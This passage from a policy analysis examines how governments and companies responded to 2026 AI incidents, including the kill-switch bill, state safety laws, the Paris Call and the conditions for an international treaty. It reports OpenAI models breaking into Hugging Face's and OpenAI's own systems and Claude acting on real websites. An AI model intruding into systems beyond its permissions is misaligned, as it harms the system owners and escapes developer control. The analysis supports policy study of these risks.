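The quickest US response to the break-in was a bill already in draft, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the events that would allow such an order, including a loss of control or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

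The draft of the AI kill switch bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors later cited the break-in as an example of what it was meant to address. This seems to fit John Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which people often attach existing proposals to new problems.

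The most important binding rules were in place before the summer. California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced models in 2025, and Illinois has one too. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model can be. On 3 September, five sponsors of the three states' laws said that the recent incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They asked the companies to agree on a common pace of development that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

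Coxon's post drew responses from people in both parties. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had proposed a treaty on superintelligence. OpenAI also asked for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four more Californian bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. Lehane wanted the national rules to apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI may be sincere, but DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a company can also expect to benefit from rules it helps to design.

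President Trump's position changed more in tone than in substance. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

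Trump also discussed AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that month. He said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could help in an emergency, but it does not restrain either country.

Other governments have not made binding commitments either. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,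 China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who has no power to compel countries to act, called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight.

The most direct request for restraint came in December, when, according to the New York Times, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not announce a pause. If the report is accurate, a government that opposes robust regulation was willing to ask for a halt when the danger was specific and affected its own security.

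### Which conditions are missing?

The five conditions for an international agreement help explain why these events have not produced one. ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated abilities without causing an accident, so the conditions about harm hardly apply to them. The other events are more directly comparable to the reactor accidents and Covid-19.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Claude's actions on real websites | Binance theft |
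|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | None for AI comparable to the IAEA | None for AI comparable to the IAEA | None for AI comparable to the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Yes, after OpenAI's disclosure | Yes, after Anthropic's disclosure | AI's part is disputed |
| Harm across borders | Very little | Very little | Yes |
| Political alignment | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Ready solution | Partly | Partly | Partly |

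The break-in resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. The cause was clear and the event frightened people in the industry, but it did little damage and gave other countries no pressing reason to demand a treaty. The Binance theft did serious harm across borders, but there was no agreement that AI was to blame. None of the events had both a clear AI cause and serious harm across borders.

Even the clear attribution depended on the companies. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, but OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers and said so publicly, which a more secretive developer might not have done. Lehane supports a legal duty to tell victims when a model breaks into their systems, which would make attribution depend less on a company's honesty.

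The lack of an institution is perhaps the most serious gap, because building one takes years. Britain and some other countries have bodies that test advanced models, but none can bring the United States and China together, draft a treaty and earn the trust of both. The IAEA was already almost thirty years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Guterres's proposal could eventually fill the gap, and countries could adopt it without waiting for a disaster.

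Work on solutions is further along. Legislators have drafted shutdown powers, and OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt its own training. But there is still no verified agreement on pace, which the state legislators asked for, so a company that slows down cannot be sure its competitors will too.

The conditions are less helpful for explaining why OpenAI paused, since most of them were missing when it did. The models had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, which gave the company a direct reason to stop. It would have less reason if a model threatened only other people. Even though its own systems had been breached, it began training a more powerful model less than six weeks after discovering what had happened.
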